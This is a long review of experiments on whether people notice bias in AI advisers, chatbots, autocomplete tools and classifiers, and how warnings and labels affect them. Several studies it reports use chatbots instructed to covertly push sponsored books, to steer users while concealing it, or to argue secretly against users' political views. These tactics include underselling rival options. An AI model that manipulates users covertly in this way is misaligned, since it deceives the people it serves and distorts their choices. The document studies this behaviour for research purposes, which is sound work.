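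One of the dilemmas was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. The researchers assumed that someone who valued caring for others above achievement would prefer the party. One adviser recommended going because it would show care for the friend. Another recommended going because it would show competence and improve the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, saying that a lasting friendship requires not overextending oneself. Participants read replies like these to eight dilemmas and chose which adviser they would want to ask.

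| Recommends the option the person's values favour | Argues from the person's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Yes | No | 29% |
| No | Yes | 40% |

The most popular adviser was the one that shared people's values but recommended the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative if it is based on something they care about. If so, disagreement doesn't necessarily make people suspicious, and they may prefer an adviser that reasons as they do to one that only tells them what they want to hear.

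There is a less interesting explanation. The researchers inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire, but someone who values friendship may still want to stay at home that evening. Suppose people ignored the reasons, always picked an adviser who recommended what they really wanted, and wanted the option that the questionnaire did not predict 40% of the time. They would choose the third adviser in 40% of cases and each of the other two in 30%, which almost exactly matches the results. Park and colleagues acknowledge that measured values may not match actual decisions. Asking participants what they would do before showing them any advice would help to show whether this explanation is right.

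Participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as dealing with a conflict with someone close or screening job applicants, without seeing what the advisers would recommend. Among people who chose an adviser, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the one that shared only their values towards the one that agreed with them fully, though neither then had a reliable lead. People may reasonably care more about an adviser's decisions when they can't inspect them first, but the tasks had also changed, so the reason for the shift is uncertain.

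People also refused all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only be consulting the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The first and last figures are the most comparable because they concern the same six tasks. All the choices were hypothetical, and people may have refused for reasons other than suspecting bias. A manager, for example, might think an AI would choose good job applicants and still feel responsible for making the choice. But the refusals show that people can like an adviser's answers without being willing to let it act unchecked.

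### Users' own tests and other people's warnings

The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction* describes a study of 254 people who had 551 conversations with chatbots, many of whom tested the chatbots with trick questions. Their trust rose afterwards whether or not they had detected a problem. They tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or a willingness to help with crimes. Jan Tolsdorf, who led the early work, thinks they lacked good methods for finding subtler ones.

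Passing a weak test should raise trust only slightly. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot is biased, and their questions would expose 30% of biased chatbots and never wrongly accuse a fair one. If the chatbot passes, the probability that it is biased should fall from 20% to 0.14/0.94, or about 15%. If the questions expose a bias, the probability should rise to 100%. If the user's trust goes up in both cases, the cause is probably something else, such as how helpful or fluent the chatbot seemed. That could be a good reason to think more highly of the chatbot's abilities, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot is fair.

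Other people can also tell users that an AI is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of being told this in a study of 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. They discussed it for three rounds with a version of ChatGPT instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without deceiving them.

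Beforehand, some participants read that the training data leaned towards the other party's sources (left for Republicans, right for Democrats). A stronger warning added true information about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT. It also included a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to oppose.

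| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | |
| Lighter warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Stronger warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The plausible range for the 28% figure is 16% to 40%. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning. General trust in chatbots fell by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The party warnings reduced persuasion more than a message, shown to another group, that said AI systems can be biased but didn't say in which direction.

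Everybody used the same model with the same instructions, so the warnings had not made it more biased. The conversations differed somewhat, because people who had read the stronger warning wrote and argued more, and the model replied to what they wrote. These readers seem to have become more combative without simply ignoring the AI.

It was reasonable to take the warnings into account, since a true warning about a source's slant is informative. But Republicans and Democrats had heard opposite warnings about the same system. Both became more likely to see it as biased against their party, and the loss of persuasion did not differ reliably between them. They were responding to the warnings, and those who resisted the AI's argument kept a belief that most economists think is wrong. The same resistance would have helped them if the AI had been arguing for something false, as in experiments that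 warn people about a real slant.

A true warning can also have little effect. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which people played a guessing game with a computer that praised them. The researchers told some players explicitly and repeatedly that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played. These players still rated the computer as more competent than players who received generic feedback did.

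Labelling a reply as AI-written may reduce people's trust in it without reducing its influence on them. In one experiment on imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality 0.64 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yet a flattering reply made both groups about equally sure that they were in the right. People who say they don't trust chatbots may therefore rely on them more than they realise.

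### AI compared with human decision-makers

How biased an AI seems also depends on what people compare it with. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked respondents how likely they thought they were to face discrimination if an AI decided who got a government job, and if a human recruiter did. A random half answered about the AI first, and the rest answered about the human first.

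People who had first thought about human recruiters considered the AI less of a problem, and those who had first thought about the AI became more critical of human recruiters. The university does not give the size of either shift, so it is hard to say how much they matter in practice. But the order of the questions cannot affect how an AI treats job applicants, and participants had no particular AI to assess. They had to rely on general ideas about people and machines, and the comparison seems to have favored the machines.

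*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments, with 2,794 people, on reactions to workplace decisions made by a person or an AI. When a decision went against them, participants thought it fairer and reacted less negatively if an AI had made it. In the first experiment, business students imagined being an intern in a dispute with another employee, and the company's human resources manager or its AI system ruled for or against them. Other experiments covered decisions such as how to divide resources and who was to blame for something.

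This result and the finding that people call chatbots biased when the chatbots disagree with them can both be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Rathje and colleagues compared an AI that disagreed with one that agreed, whereas Choi and Chao compared an AI with a person when both gave bad news. People could dislike bad news from any source and still suspect a manager of a personal grudge more readily than they would suspect software. The AI's advantage probably doesn't extend to every kind of judgment, since people trusted the same advice about personal conflicts more when it seemed to come from a person.

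Choi and Chao found that AI seemed fairer than a human partly because people regard it as unemotional. A lack of emotion is a sensible reason to rule out a grudge but not bias, since a system that has learned from the decisions of prejudiced managers can repeat their prejudice. In the last experiment, reminding people that AI can be biased narrowed the gap in perceived fairness.

The reminder changed how fair the AI seemed without changing the AI, much as the question order did in the survey and the party warnings did with ChatGPT. Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI could exploit this by pointing to human failings without showing that their own system is fair. For example, an employer could make biased hiring software more acceptable by talking about prejudiced recruiters. Fair software would presumably benefit from the same publicity, so public approval would not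 be evidence that the software was fair.

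## Experiments with a hidden slant where there is no right answer

When someone asks a chatbot to recommend a novel or help with an essay on the death penalty, there is no right answer to check its response against. To study bias in such cases, researchers have built AI systems with a hidden slant and asked users afterwards whether they noticed it.

A book recommendation can't be checked against a correct answer, because people with different tastes can reasonably choose different books. One solution is to pick at random which book the AI favours. The draw is unrelated to the book's quality or the customer's taste, so an adviser working for the customer would ignore it. Any extra help the chosen book gets is therefore bias, even if the book is excellent.

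### Choosing a book

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants chose between two products with the help of a shopping assistant that subtly pushed one of them. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other product, and 39% did not notice the steering. But the purchase was hypothetical, so participants had little reason to care what they picked.

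People had more at stake in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The participants, 2,012 American eBook readers, each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. (The researchers later had to pay them its price instead, but nobody knew this at the time.) In each session, the computer randomly chose a fifth of the books that came up to be "sponsored".

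The researchers compared five conditions:

- **Search placement.** People used an ordinary search page, which listed sponsored books first.
- **Chat placement.** People asked a chatbot, which showed the sponsored book first but gave every book its original catalogue description.
- **Chat persuasion.** The chatbot wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never admit it.
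- **Labelled persuasion.** The chatbot pushed the sponsored book strongly, but participants read beforehand that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each one.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book without raising suspicion.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Accuracy of those who did | Detection score |
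|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Compared with that rate, listing the sponsored books first made little difference, and neither did replacing the search page with a chatbot. Telling the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference with all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

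The chatbots' descriptions help to explain why. Nearly every sponsored book got superlatives or emotional language, but the best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them. The models picked these tactics themselves, so the researchers can't be sure that the tactics caused the choices. If they did, the slant would have been harder to spot than a sales pitch, because a customer who hasn't read the other four books can't easily tell that the chatbot has undersold them. Fact-checking wouldn't have helped much either, because the models seldom used plainly false claims to praise a book.

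Chat persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices about 41 percentage points above chance, while concealed persuasion raised it about 21. To avoid suspicion, the chatbots wrote descriptions of more equal length and did less to tie the sponsored book to the customer's tastes, which cut their influence by about half.

### What the detection score measures

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of all the books from their session and marked the ones they thought the system had favoured. The detection score was the share of marked books that were sponsored. Someone who marked two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%. Anyone who said no scored zero.

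The average score under chat persuasion was 17.9%, mostly because only 22.3% of people reported any bias when asked the yes-or-no question. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

The participants who answered yes, 22.3% of the total, did about four times as well as chance. One book in five was sponsored, so marking a book at random would have given them an average score of 20%. Everyone who answered no scored zero, so the average across all participants would then have been about 4.5%. The actual average was 17.9%, which is below 20% only because most participants answered no.

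The score also doesn't show how many people would have called a fair chatbot biased. No group in the experiment used one. The nearest thing is the chat placement condition, where the order of the books was the only thing that favoured the sponsored one, and 10.7% of people reported bias there. Most of the books they marked were not sponsored, so many of these reports were probably false alarms, at least as far as sponsorship goes. (The catalogue came from two lists of the best books since 2010, so a participant who complained of a bias towards recent favourites would have had a point.)

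If 10.7% is roughly the false alarm rate, chat persuasion raised reports of bias by only about 12 percentage points. Concealed persuasion raised them by 4 points, which could easily be chance. People who reported bias in the concealed condition marked the right books more often than those in the chat placement condition, so a few of them had noticed real bias. But a company that counted only complaints could hardly have distinguished its secretly slanted chatbot from one that merely listed the sponsored book first.

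Users' satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the slant either. People rated their overall experience at 4.16 on a five-point scale with both the persuading chatbot and the one that used catalogue descriptions.

### Labels

In the labelled condition, everyone had read that the chatbot would promote certain products, and the labels showed which ones. Even so, 60% said they had noticed no bias. Some may have ignored the warning and the labels, but others probably thought that open promotion doesn't count as bias. If so, asking people whether they noticed bias will also have failed to identify those in the other conditions who recognised a sales pitch and thought it normal for a shop.

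The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, from 61.2% to 55.5%. The plausible range is from a reduction of about 13 points to an increase of 1, so labels may help somewhat, but they left most of the chatbot's influence intact. The labelled group took part a few weeks after the group without labels, though there is no obvious reason that would matter much.

Unlike the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, the chatbots did not exaggerate more when customers knew about the conflict of interest. They used almost the same tactics with or without labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. This consistency should have made their bias easier to correct for, but a single shopping session gave customers little chance to learn how large it was.

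### After the truth came out

Before learning about the sponsorship, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Salvi and colleagues then told them the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

In the chat persuasion condition, the share of people keeping the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4% after they learned how the chatbot had influenced their choice. Of the roughly 150 who had first kept their book, 26 (about one in six) now took the dollar, compared with about one in thirteen in the search condition. The researchers conclude that persuasion had created genuine conviction, because most people stood by their choice.

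That conclusion seems too strong. Participants could swap the book for a dollar but not for another book. A participant who passed over a thriller because the chatbot called it slow might regret that after learning the truth, yet still prefer the book she has to a dollar. Some of the people who kept their book had also chosen an unsponsored one, so they had less reason to change their minds. A better test would have let everyone choose again from the same five books, with neutral descriptions.

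The labelled group's figure also fell, by 5.0 points, although its members had known about the sponsorship all along. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people had noticed the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot talked. This explanation fits the labels' small effect on choices. But the debriefing also told people they had been in a study of manipulation, and some may have taken the dollar in protest.

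### Autocomplete with an opinion

A bookseller's customers know that someone is recommending something to them, but people using autocomplete may not, because the software's suggestion becomes part of their own sentence.

Technology Networks' *Using AI Can Shift Your Opinion* describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a biased AI writing assistant, which influenced their opinions as well as their wording. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Jakesch warns that as such tools become more powerful, society may need to govern the opinions built into them more carefully.

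*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. The details here come from *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words, all in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

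People who had the suggestions ended up more favourable to testing than those who wrote alone, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The list had a weaker effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to put biased views into their own writing. This is plausible, but repeated exposure could also explain some of the difference, because the suggestions kept appearing while people wrote, whereas a reader could skim the list once and forget it.

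The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions, so reading the suggestions may be enough to cause it. But participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the average participant in other ways. Some may also have rejected the AI's wording but made the same point in their own words.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see whose views changed. People with the biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the views of people without it stayed the same.

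These people may not have made a mistake. Someone who had never thought about standardised testing may have come across a good argument for it, and there is no correct answer to show that the new opinion is worse than the old one. The problem is that the assistant argued only for the side the researchers had chosen. With the opposite instructions, it would probably have moved people the other way.

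### Did the writers notice?

About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking.

The first finding has the same gap as the book experiment, because nobody used a balanced assistant. The comparison groups had either a list of arguments or no AI at all. If three-quarters of people would also call a balanced assistant balanced, the writers couldn't tell a slanted assistant from a balanced one, but if nearly everyone would, some of the writers had noticed the slant. The wording of the question makes this harder to judge, because someone might call a suggestion reasonable while knowing it gave only one side.

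People's opinions shifted on average, so the denials of influence can't all be right. But most of them could be, because an average shift of half a point could come from a quarter of the writers moving two points each. To find out, the researchers would have to compare each person's denial with how far that person's opinion moved, and even that wouldn't be conclusive, because opinions also drift for other reasons.

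People will probably miss this kind of influence. They usually judge their own bias by introspection, so a writer who wonders whether the software has affected her will probably examine her own thoughts. She will find an opinion and the arguments she has just written for it, and both will feel like hers. If she didn't write down her view beforehand, she has nothing to compare it with. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

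### Warnings

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected warnings to help.

This result is surprising because warnings about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, and some warnings have helped in experiments where users could check the AI's answers. Perhaps the effect of a warning depends on what people are doing when they encounter the bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were arguing with a chatbot that disagreed with them, so a warning gave them a reason to resist arguments they already wanted to resist, whereas the essay writers were getting the assistant's help to finish their sentences. The warnings also differed, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's most effective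 ones linked the AI to a political party that the reader opposed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues could also have missed a modest benefit, because their 1,097 participants were divided among several groups.

A warning after the essay comes too late to change how someone reads the suggestions. It can only prompt them to undo the suggestions' influence, which requires knowing what they would otherwise have thought. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings have to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work.

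*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings of this kind on 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot tried to manipulate them at ten points. For instance, it called one hotel "a boutique gem" and described the other in a single plain sentence, although the first had lower ratings and cost more. For some participants, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI detected manipulation, and a message named the suspected trick.

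People went along with the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time without help and 53.7% of the time with the barking dog. Compliance did not reliably fall when people were briefed on the tricks before the conversation, or when a version of the dog made them type a reply before they could continue.

The result supports Williams-Ceci's suggestion about timing, but each group had only about 30 people. It also doesn't show that the dog made anyone a better judge of the chatbot. People may decline a suggestion simply because the dog barked at it. The researchers could have tested for this by having the dog bark at harmless messages as well.

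### Noticing a slant and resisting it

Participants in the same experiment could flag any message they thought was manipulative. Four in five never flagged a manipulative message, and the dog made little difference. Poonsiriwong and colleagues take this as a sign that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate, because the dog's warning improved resistance without improving recognition. However, a person who has just watched the dog bark at a message may see no point in flagging it too.

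The manipulation could be detected. Two of the researchers read a sample of 150 messages without knowing which were meant to be manipulative, and each found manipulation in 88% of the manipulative messages and only 2% of the neutral ones. They had designed the experiment and knew what to look for, but the participants who read the briefing also had definitions of the five tricks, and they flagged very little. The researchers were looking for manipulation, while the participants were trying to plan a holiday. So when people are using a source for something else, they may miss a slant they are able to recognise.

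Do people who notice a slant escape its influence? The book experiment can't settle this. Suppose that everyone who noticed the bias went back to choosing at random, and so picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. To produce the overall figure of 61.2% under chat persuasion, the people who noticed nothing must then have picked one 73% of the time. Applying the same two rates to the labelled group, where 39.9% noticed, gives:

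0.399 × 20% + 0.601 × 73% = 52%

The actual figure was 55.5%, and chance could explain the difference. But if noticing the bias gave no protection, the labelled group should have stayed at 61.2%, and chance could also explain the gap between 61.2% and 55.5%. The labels may have failed because people noticed the bias and followed the advice anyway, or because the labels helped too few people notice it.

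Werner and colleagues offer more direct evidence. The 61% of their participants who noticed the steering still tended to choose the product the assistant pushed, although the effect was weaker than among those who didn't notice. This isn't necessarily irrational, since a customer can know that a salesman is pushing a bag and still decide that he is right about it. But the researchers varied which product the assistant pushed, so many of these participants would have been just as convinced by its case for the other one.

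Werner and colleagues asked about steering only after people had chosen, and they had no non-steering assistant for comparison. Some of the 61% may therefore have been people who would suspect any shopping assistant of trying to influence them. A customer with only that general suspicion wouldn't know which parts of the advice to discount.

### A hidden slant over eight weeks

All these experiments used an unfamiliar AI for a single session. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to testing a system that people rely on. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks to do things like plan trips and check facts. The participants' trust in it rose slightly over that time. The researchers then secretly changed its instructions for some of them.

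For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the altered chatbot argued against the user's view of it. The other participants kept using the original chatbot, which gave the study the fair comparison that the book and essay experiments lacked.

On a five-point scale, people who used the altered chatbot rated the platform only 0.12 points more biased than people who used the original one. They should have been unusually likely to notice the slant, because it always ran against their own opinion. A chatbot slanted toward their opinion would probably have raised the bias ratings even less.

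One reason for the small difference is that 40% of the people with the altered chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. This also limited the chatbot's influence on opinions, which moved by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, about a tenth of the shift that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found with autocomplete. In that experiment, people had to write an essay on the chosen topic with suggestions appearing as they typed, whereas ordinary users seldom raise any particular political question. The shift it found is therefore a poor guide to how far a slanted assistant would move the average user, though it may be a fair guide for people who write about politics.

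At the end of the study, some of the people who had used the original chatbot talked once with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income. They rated it far more biased than a comparison group rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. This difference was about ten times as large as the one the hidden slant produced. The open argument also moved opinions about ten times as far, by 0.49 points. So the chatbot that people most readily recognised as biased also persuaded them most, probably because it argued its position at length, while the chatbot with the hidden slant added a sentence or two.

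Velez and colleagues argue that companies will struggle to persuade people both strongly and secretly, and the results of the concealed condition in the book experiment are consistent with this. But the participants' reactions to the hidden slant would have given a company only a faint signal that something was wrong. People with the altered chatbot were slightly less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it after the study, but they used it about as much as everyone else during the eight weeks and trusted it about as much at the end.

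## Experiments with a biased AI where answers can be checked

When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure how biased an AI is and how much of that bias its users pick up, though the users may be unable to detect either. Some experiments use tasks that anyone can get right by looking carefully, while others use diagnoses that trained clinicians often get wrong.

### How a small human bias grew

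Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, first asked 50 people to judge whether groups of 12 faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Each person saw 100 groups for half a second each. Each face was a blend of a sad and a happy photograph of the same person, so the researchers knew the right answer for every group. The right answer was "more sad" exactly half the time, but people gave that answer 53% of the time.

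The researchers trained an algorithm on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad. The bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15. To find out why, they trained the same algorithm on other sets of labels.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of labels | Bias of labels (points) | Bias of trained algorithm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
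| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random | 50% | 3 | 50 |

A bias of 50 points means that the algorithm answered "more sad" every time. This was the best it could do with random labels, because the faces didn't help predict them. If 53 of every 100 labels are "more sad", always giving that answer matches 53% of them, whereas giving it at random 53% of the time matches only about 50%. People's answers were partly random too, and this noise made the algorithm more biased, probably because it leaned towards "more sad" wherever the faces were little help in predicting the label.

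Another 50 people then did the task with the algorithm. In each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the algorithm's and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched 33% of the time. Their first answers in each trial, given before they saw the algorithm's, also changed. They had answered "more sad" 50% of the time before working with the algorithm, and 61% of the time by the last 50 trials.

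Other groups did the same task with false information about whose answers they were seeing.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first 50 trials | "More sad" in last 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 51% | 61% |
| Algorithm | Another person | 51% | 55% |
| Other people | Algorithm | 49% | 55% |

People did not become more biased when they saw answers they knew came from other people. So the algorithm's stronger bias and people's belief that the answers came from an algorithm both contributed to the increase in bias.

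Participants had some reason to learn from the algorithm, since nobody told them the right answers and they had heard that it had been trained for the task. Glickman and Sharot accept that people who think an AI is better than they are may be perfectly rational to learn from it. But the bias became harder to notice as participants' answers moved closer to the algorithm's. At first the algorithm answered "more sad" about 15 percentage points more often than they did, and by the end the gap was about 4 points. The customer who kept moving towards dispatcher A's estimates lost the evidence of bias in the same way.

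### Agreement and disagreement with the AI

An AI that agrees with its users gives them little reason to reconsider. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans estimated from photographs of faces the chance that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's answer, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate. People hardly changed a confident estimate when the AI agreed with it. When the AI contradicted a confident estimate, they moved further towards the AI's answer than undecided people did, whether or not the AI was right.

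This is surprising, because a confident person should usually move less. If an AI is right 80% of the time and disagrees with them, someone who was 95% sure should drop to 83%, and someone who was 50% sure should drop to 20%. Participants needed to know how reliable the AI was to calculate this exactly, but the pattern also appeared among those who had been told. People have no stake in a stranger's age, which may be why participants deferred to the AI when it contradicted them instead of suspecting it of bias, as people do in political arguments.

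If people correct themselves mainly when an AI contradicts them, they will tend to keep a bias they share with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of such a shared bias, in which 46 people decided whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. People often neglect how rare a disease is, so they suspect dengue too often. One version of the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases, so it was biased in the same direction. The two biases reinforced each other, and the biased AI made it harder for users to judge when to rely on it. The study was small, but it is one of the few to test a shared bias where the right answer is known.

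### Feeling influenced and being influenced

Glickman and Sharot used a different task to test whether 120 participants knew how much an AI had affected them. In each trial, participants watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. They did 30 trials with each of three algorithms. One was always right, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight the algorithm should have in a joint answer before they saw the algorithm's estimate.

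People's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average after they used the biased algorithm, compared with 0.6 points before they used any algorithm. A separate group of 50 people used only the biased algorithm, for 150 trials, and became about 5 points more biased. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The noisy algorithm had no reliable effect on bias or accuracy, even though it was about as inaccurate as the biased one.

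At the end, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced their responses, from 1 to 7. They rated the accurate algorithm about a point higher than the biased one, but when the researchers put the two algorithms' effects on responses on a common scale, they found no reliable difference. People also felt about equally influenced by the biased and noisy algorithms, although only the biased one had pushed their estimates in one direction. Perhaps they realised that the biased algorithm was poor and so assumed it had little effect on them.

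The comparison is less exact than it sounds, because it sets an increase in bias against a reduction in error. One of the researchers' two methods divided the change in bias by people's original bias, which was close to zero on average, so small differences could have changed the result a lot. The word "responses" could also have referred to the joint answers, in which people were free to give the accurate algorithm more weight. The experiment is decent evidence that people underestimate a biased AI's influence, but it doesn't show whether they can detect the bias, because the researchers didn't ask participants whether an algorithm was biased or in which direction.

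Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, on a question with a less definite answer. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Fifty people looked at these pictures, three at a time for a second and a half. Before and after seeing them, they chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. They chose the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after, while the choices of a group who saw abstract patterns barely changed. The participants knew that an AI had made the pictures.

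### Biased data and biased performance

People might catch a bias earlier if they could see what an AI had learned from. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes experiments in which Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and Shyam Sundar tested this with 769 people and a prototype that was supposed to recognise emotions in faces. In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black, so a system trained on them could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. In the second, some participants saw training data with only white faces. The third added the opposite arrangements and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated, and recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants.

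The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most people noticed no bias. They typically noticed it only when they saw the system misread Black people's emotions but read white people's correctly. "Bias in performance is very, very persuasive," Chen told Penn State, adding that people who saw it ignored the training data.

This makes sense, because a viewer can check the system's performance one face at a time. If it labels a smiling woman as sad, the viewer can see the mistake from that face alone, and a few more like it will suggest a pattern. But the training data can be biased even when every label is correct. To see that bias, a viewer has to compare the races of the happy and sad faces.

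It may be unfair to expect this of ordinary viewers. They had to notice that race and emotion went together, realise that a machine could learn this connection, and conclude that it would treat some people worse. Someone might have noticed that the happy faces were white but not known how such systems learn. The question was about how the system treated people, so a "no bias" answer doesn't show which step a viewer missed.

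An earlier experiment suggests that people can make at least part of this inference when someone draws their attention to race, so noticing the pattern may be harder than drawing the inference. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), 597 people expected a system to be fairer, and trusted it more, when they saw signs of racial diversity in its training data or among the people who labelled the data.

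Some participants in the later study did notice the bias. According to *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Black participants saw more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black. General suspicion of AI can't easily explain this, because it should have raised their ratings in the other conditions too. They may have looked harder at data that portrayed their own group badly, as people do with other unwelcome claims. But they were less likely to object when the happy faces were Black and the sad ones were white, even though that data linked race to emotion just as strongly.

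### Warnings about errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in a task easy enough for participants to catch all of the AI's mistakes. Participants classified pictures of imaginary tissue as diseased or healthy by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong about ten. All ten had the same narrow majority (60% light cells in the first experiment, 60% dark in the others), and on these the AI always gave the answer for the opposite colour. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

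The warnings differed between experiments. In the first, each of the 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third, with 198 and 243 people, some participants read only that AI can help reduce human error, and others also read that it can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture the AI got wrong.

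| | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Warned | 17% | 14% |
| Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| **Third experiment** | | |
| Warned | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

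Warned people made fewer errors in every comparison, but only some of the differences were reliable. The evidence is clearest in the second experiment, where the warned group made about half as many errors overall. In the first experiment, people who saw the "20% wrong" message made reliably fewer errors than people given no information, but only in the second half of the trials with the AI. They did not make reliably fewer errors than people who saw the "80% correct" message, so there is little evidence that the wording mattered.

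In the third experiment, the warning made no reliable difference while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, unwarned people still made more errors than people who had never used it, but warned people did not reliably make more. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias that remained after people stopped using the AI. They may be right, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups (15% against 24%) could be due to chance.

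Most participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, including 82% of those without a warning in the second experiment and 81% in the third. They also estimated its error rate fairly well. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about accuracy gave the best estimate, 22% when the true figure was 17%, yet they followed the AI's bad advice most often. A user can know that an AI is sometimes wrong without knowing which answers to reject. The researchers did not ask whether participants had noticed that all the errors concerned the same kind of picture. That question would have better tested whether they had detected the bias.

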